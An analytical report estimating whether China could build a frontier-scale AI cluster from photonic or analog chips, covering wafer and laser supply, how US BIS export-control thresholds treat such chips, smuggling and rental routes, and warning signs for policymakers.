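SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, forecast that factories worldwide would be able to process the equivalent of about 33.6 million 200 mm wafers a month in 2025, including roughly 10 million in China. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, so China's share equals about 4.5 million 300 mm wafers a month. Well over 90% of world capacity is for processes older than 7 nm.

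The photonic dies would therefore take up about 1.6% of one month of China's capacity, and the TPUs about 0.3%. Even if only a tenth of that capacity could make suitable logic, the TPUs would take up about 3% of a month on those lines.

But most of this capacity is already in use. SMIC, China's largest foundry, could process about a million 200 mm wafers a month in 2025 and ran at more than 90% of capacity. Its spare capacity was probably in the low tens of thousands of 300 mm wafers a month, enough for the TPUs but not for the photonic dies. A government that wanted the chips badly enough could displace other customers' orders.

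### Photonics lines, lasers and testing

Silicon photonics is a much smaller industry, and foundries rarely publish its wafer counts, so output has to be estimated roughly from revenue. Tower Semiconductor, one of the larger suppliers, had roughly $100 million in silicon photonics revenue in 2024. If a 200 mm wafer sold for $5,000, that would be 20,000 wafers. Lightmatter's dies would fill about 183,000 wafers of that size, or about nine years of production at Tower's estimated 2024 rate. Production has grown quickly since then, but mostly to make optical links for AI data centres, whose owners would compete for the same production lines.

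This bottleneck could ease within a few years. An older logic factory can convert to photonics without the newest lithography if it buys wafers with a buried glass layer and adds steps for making waveguides and germanium detectors.

The table lists what else 3.02 million Lightmatter packages would need. The laser count is based on an assumed 100 mW of light from each laser, and the testing row on an assumed hour per photonic die.

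| Input | Amount | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 nm control-chip wafers | about 26,000 | Advanced factories, which US rules target |
| Lasers | 48 million | Demand from data-centre links |
| Test stations | 1,380 for a year | Cost |

Testing looks expensive but manageable. Lasers are harder, because silicon emits light poorly and manufacturers usually make lasers from indium phosphide on separate lines. With 10 mW lasers, the number needed would rise to 480 million. Packaging requires aligning fibres and dies precisely, but Chinese companies make a large share of the world's optical transceivers, so they have more experience with this step than with most others.

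The control chips are probably the worst problem for a country trying to get around export controls. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), introduced a licence requirement for supplies to Chinese factories that make certain advanced chips. For logic, the restriction covers processes at 16/14 nm or smaller and any process that uses non-planar (fin-shaped) transistors. It therefore covers Lightmatter's 12 nm control chips, and the cluster would need far more of this restricted logic than a purely digital 12 nm cluster. A 28 nm control chip like PACE's would avoid the restriction, but it would be larger and slower.

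Analog flash chips avoid most of these difficulties. They need no lasers or photonics lines, and microcontroller makers already use 40 nm processes with built-in flash. A wafer shortage is unlikely to make this approach fail.

The rules would restrict only part of the 3D NAND design. The IBM and Micron arrays have 48 tiers, which is below the 128 layers at which the US restriction on flash factories starts. The design's 14 nm logic die would be restricted, but a 28 nm replacement would not.

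### What China is attempting

In June 2026, Shanghai Jiao Tong University opened the Shanghai Key Laboratory of Integrated Photonic Computing Chips and Systems. Stan (2026), in *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs*, describes it as a joint effort with Lightelligence, the maker of PACE. According to Jiang (2026), in *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI*, the laboratory's researchers will work on chip architectures, integration with silicon, optical components, algorithms and commercial uses. Neither report includes a production target.

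The laboratory's director, Zou Weiwen, called photonic computing an important route to more computing power and listed its advantages as bandwidth, latency and energy efficiency, without mentioning density. Zou also cautioned that researchers still have to overcome fundamental scientific challenges before the hardware reaches its theoretical performance (Jiang). Since Zou has every reason to promote the new laboratory, this caution is good evidence that manufacturing is not the only remaining obstacle.

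Lightelligence's shares rose roughly 380% on their first day of trading in Hong Kong in April, and the company claims to be the first to deploy hybrid optical-electronic computing on a large scale (Stan). The term "large scale" is vague, but matching the reference cluster would take about 6 million PACE 2 cards, counting only their optical arrays.

A second announcement is about manufacturing. Uko (2026) reports in *Chinese startup claims photonic chip production without DUV lithography* that the Chinese start-up Prinano says it can make photonic chips on 200 mm wafers by nanoimprint, at 90% lower cost. Nanoimprint presses a patterned stamp into a soft coating on the wafer, instead of projecting the pattern with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light.

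The claim is plausible for photonics because waveguides are hundreds of nanometres wide. Stamping would reduce dependence on foreign lithography machines, but its value to a country under export controls is less obvious, since Chinese factories already own many older machines that can print such patterns. The stamp also has to be accurate to within a nanometre or two for some components, and its defects repeat on every wafer it touches. Even if the whole claim holds up, the devices stay the same size, so the factory would still need 183,000 wafers, along with all the lasers and control chips.

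So far, the Chinese photonics effort consists of a laboratory, a manufacturing claim and a company that sells specialised processors. None of these comes with a count of shipped chips or a measured result on a frontier-size model.

### How the US rules measure a chip

US rules set limits per chip, using two numbers. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of MACs per second × bit length

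The factor of 2 makes this the same as TOPS times the number of bits. BIS's 2022 rules used "bits × TOPS", and companies complained that the industry had no consistent definition of "operations". BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that measure with the present formula, which removes the ambiguity over whether a MAC is one operation or two.

The second number is performance density:

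performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in mm²

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the full text of the entry, known as 3A090. It has two tiers, and the upper one carries the stricter licence requirements:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
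| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres. For 8-bit chips, a TPP of 4,800 means 600 TOPS, and a performance density of 5.92 means 0.74 TOPS/mm². The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and a performance density of 19.4, far over both limits.

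When calculating performance density, BIS counts only the area of logic dies made on a process with non-planar transistors. This excludes anything at 28 nm and usually the photonic dies as well. The exclusion is presumably meant to stop designers from lowering a chip's density by adding cheap silicon made on older processes.

This makes the rule stricter for a mixed package. If an improved version of Lightmatter's processor reached 150 TOPS in its 16-bit format, its TPP would be 2,400. Dividing that by the 510 mm² estimated for its control chips gives a density of 4.7, which would put the processor in the lower tier. If the 1,398 mm² of photonic dies also counted, the density would be 1.3 and the processor would be free of controls.

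A chip with no non-planar logic has an applicable area of zero, and the definition of performance density doesn't cover division by zero. The most natural reading is that such a chip has no performance density and only the 4,800 limit applies. An exporter would want BIS to confirm that reading before relying on it.

BIS's latest rule seems to have left the definition of performance density unchanged. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November and amends the part of the regulations that contains 3A090, but its summary mentions no change to performance density. The list of changes in the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), does not mention one either.

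### Where photonic and analog chips fall

This table applies the TPP formula to the chips' stated throughputs.

| Chip | TPP | Over 4,800? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythic M1076 | 200 | No |
| IBM 64-core, fast mode | 505 | No |
| Google's first TPU | 736 | No |
| Lightmatter's processor | 1,048 | No |
| Homodyne processor, at 6 bits | 6,000 to 36,000 | Yes |
| Alibaba Hanguang 800 | 6,600 | Yes |
| Dongfang Suanxin DF1000 | 8,320 | Yes |
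| Neurophos module (planned) | 1,000,000 | Yes |

No finished photonic or analog chip here reaches a total processing performance of 1,600, so density doesn't affect whether these chips are controlled. A buyer could import any number of them without a 3A090 licence, though other rules might apply. The two optical designs over the limit exceed it based on their makers' figures. BIS assumes the highest throughput a manufacturer claims in its brochure, so a photonics company that advertises a projected figure could make its own chip subject to export controls.

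The wording of the rule leaves some doubt about optical chips. The entry covers circuits with "one or more digital processing units". Its examples include in-memory processors, which gives BIS a good basis for controlling analog memory chips, but they don't include optical processors. A lawyer could argue that an optical array isn't a digital processing unit and that its operations don't count, although nearly every such product also contains digital circuits. Bit length is also uncertain, because BIS uses the length of the inputs while analog designers often quote the accuracy of the result.

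The supercomputer rules would also not cover these machines, but for a different reason. In 2022, BIS defined a supercomputer by its 64-bit or 32-bit throughput within a volume of 41,600 cubic feet. An array accurate to 4 or 8 bits has no throughput at either precision, regardless of its size.

A separate rule could apply to the control chips. When a foundry or packaging company exports advanced logic at 16/14 nm or below, it must presume that the logic is a controlled data-centre chip. One way to overcome the presumption is to show that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit is somewhat higher in later years for packages without high-bandwidth memory. Lightmatter's package has 50 billion transistors, so a Chinese company that ordered a similar design from a foreign foundry would face the presumption even though the processor's TPP is low. The November rule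 also narrowed the ways to overcome it for designers in countries that need a licence.

None of this stops a Chinese company from making photonic chips in a Chinese factory for Chinese customers. The US influences such production mainly through the supply of equipment, which is less restricted for older lines.

### Other ways around the controls

Smuggling has delivered far more computing power than photonics. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, SemiAnalysis, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips have ended up in China. That is equivalent to about 2.1 million H100s if the figure covers only the GPUs, or about 0.8 to 1 million if it includes servers and cooling. Either way, it amounts to at least eight reference clusters.

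Part of the evidence for bypass comes from public trade data, in which China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records shipping to China. Some of this gap doesn't indicate bypass, because China lists the country where goods were made while Taiwan lists their first destination, and the category includes ordinary servers. But servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which points to AI hardware.

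Nanos and colleagues estimate the value visible in trade statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 each, that would buy 27,500 servers, which would draw about 0.4 gigawatts at 14 kW apiece. The rest of the 1.5 gigawatts depends on earlier years, other channels such as re-exports from the United States, and SemiAnalysis's private data. Even 0.4 gigawatts would be enough for a few reference clusters.

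China could also import chips under license. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing sales to China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, such as NVIDIA's H200. If BIS approved the sale of 100,000 H200s, they would match the reference cluster.

Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad. The November rule requires a licence to supply a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China access to more than 12 million TPP in total (Morrison Foerster). This threshold equals only about 760 H100s, so the rule covers any cluster useful for frontier training.

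Domestic 7 nm chips are the most direct competitor to photonics. The Horinger site's 217,000 Ascend dies, at about 665 mm² each, would require 2,700 wafers if every die worked, or 5,400 at a 50% yield. Scaled up to the reference cluster, the total is 3,300 to 6,700 wafers, and Lightmatter's control chips alone would need several times as many.

| Route | Evidence in late 2026 | Scale in H100s |
|---|---|---|
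| Diverted NVIDIA GPUs | Estimate, partly from trade data | 0.8 to 2.1 million |
| Domestic 7 nm chips | One large site | 81,000 |
| 14 nm logic on stacked DRAM | Cluster planned by year-end | about 530 |
| Photonic or analog chips | No published cluster | unknown, probably very small |

Tighter enforcement could change the order. NVIDIA has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. If smuggling and overseas rental both ended, photonics would become more attractive, but so would every other domestic option, and most of those are further along in development.

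### Two policy readings

On the measured figures, low density protects the export controls. A country that built the reference cluster from today's photonic processors would need several years of photonics output, tens of millions of lasers and a site drawing more than 500 MW. Suppliers would notice the orders, and satellite images would show the power lines and cooling equipment. Rival governments would have time to respond, and the finished cluster would already be far behind the frontier.

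The other reading is that controls written around transistors could miss a sudden gain. If the homodyne processor worked at its full stated speed and efficiency, its optical grids would draw only about 22 MW even with fast receivers, so the site could pass for an ordinary data centre. Most of the wafers would be thin-film lithium niobate for the modulators, but China is well placed to supply these because NanoLN, a company in Jinan, is one of the main producers. A design good enough to threaten the controls would therefore be much harder to spot than a poor one, so slow and visible construction offers little protection against a breakthrough.

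A breakthrough on that scale would still need memory, networking, software and higher factory output, so a large cluster would probably follow a convincing demonstration by a year or more. Rewriting "digital processing units" to include optical and analog ones would take little effort and remove the doubt about whether the rules cover imports. It would not affect chips that China makes for itself, for which early warning matters more.

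### Warning signs

Several developments would be visible from outside, roughly in the order they would appear:

- A photonic processor exceeds 0.28 TOPS/mm², the density of Google's 28 nm TPU, with its converters, lasers and control chips included and every channel running at once. Lightmatter's is at 0.047 without its control chips.
- A team trains a language model with billions of weights on optical or analog hardware, or serves one at a competitive speed. Accuracy alone would mean much less.
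- Chinese groups that have published regularly on large photonic arrays go quiet, or a company that sells optical links moves its engineers to computing.
- Factories order silicon wafers with a buried glass layer, or thin-film lithium niobate, in quantities that sales of optical links can't explain. Tens of thousands of wafers a year would be worth investigating.
- Laser purchases run tens of millions ahead of transceiver production.
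- A mature-node foundry reserves 10,000 or more wafers for one accelerator customer. Analog flash chips would show up here and nowhere in the laser or photonics data.
- A Chinese cloud company offers photonic or analog computing at a published price, with enough capacity for outside customers to test it.
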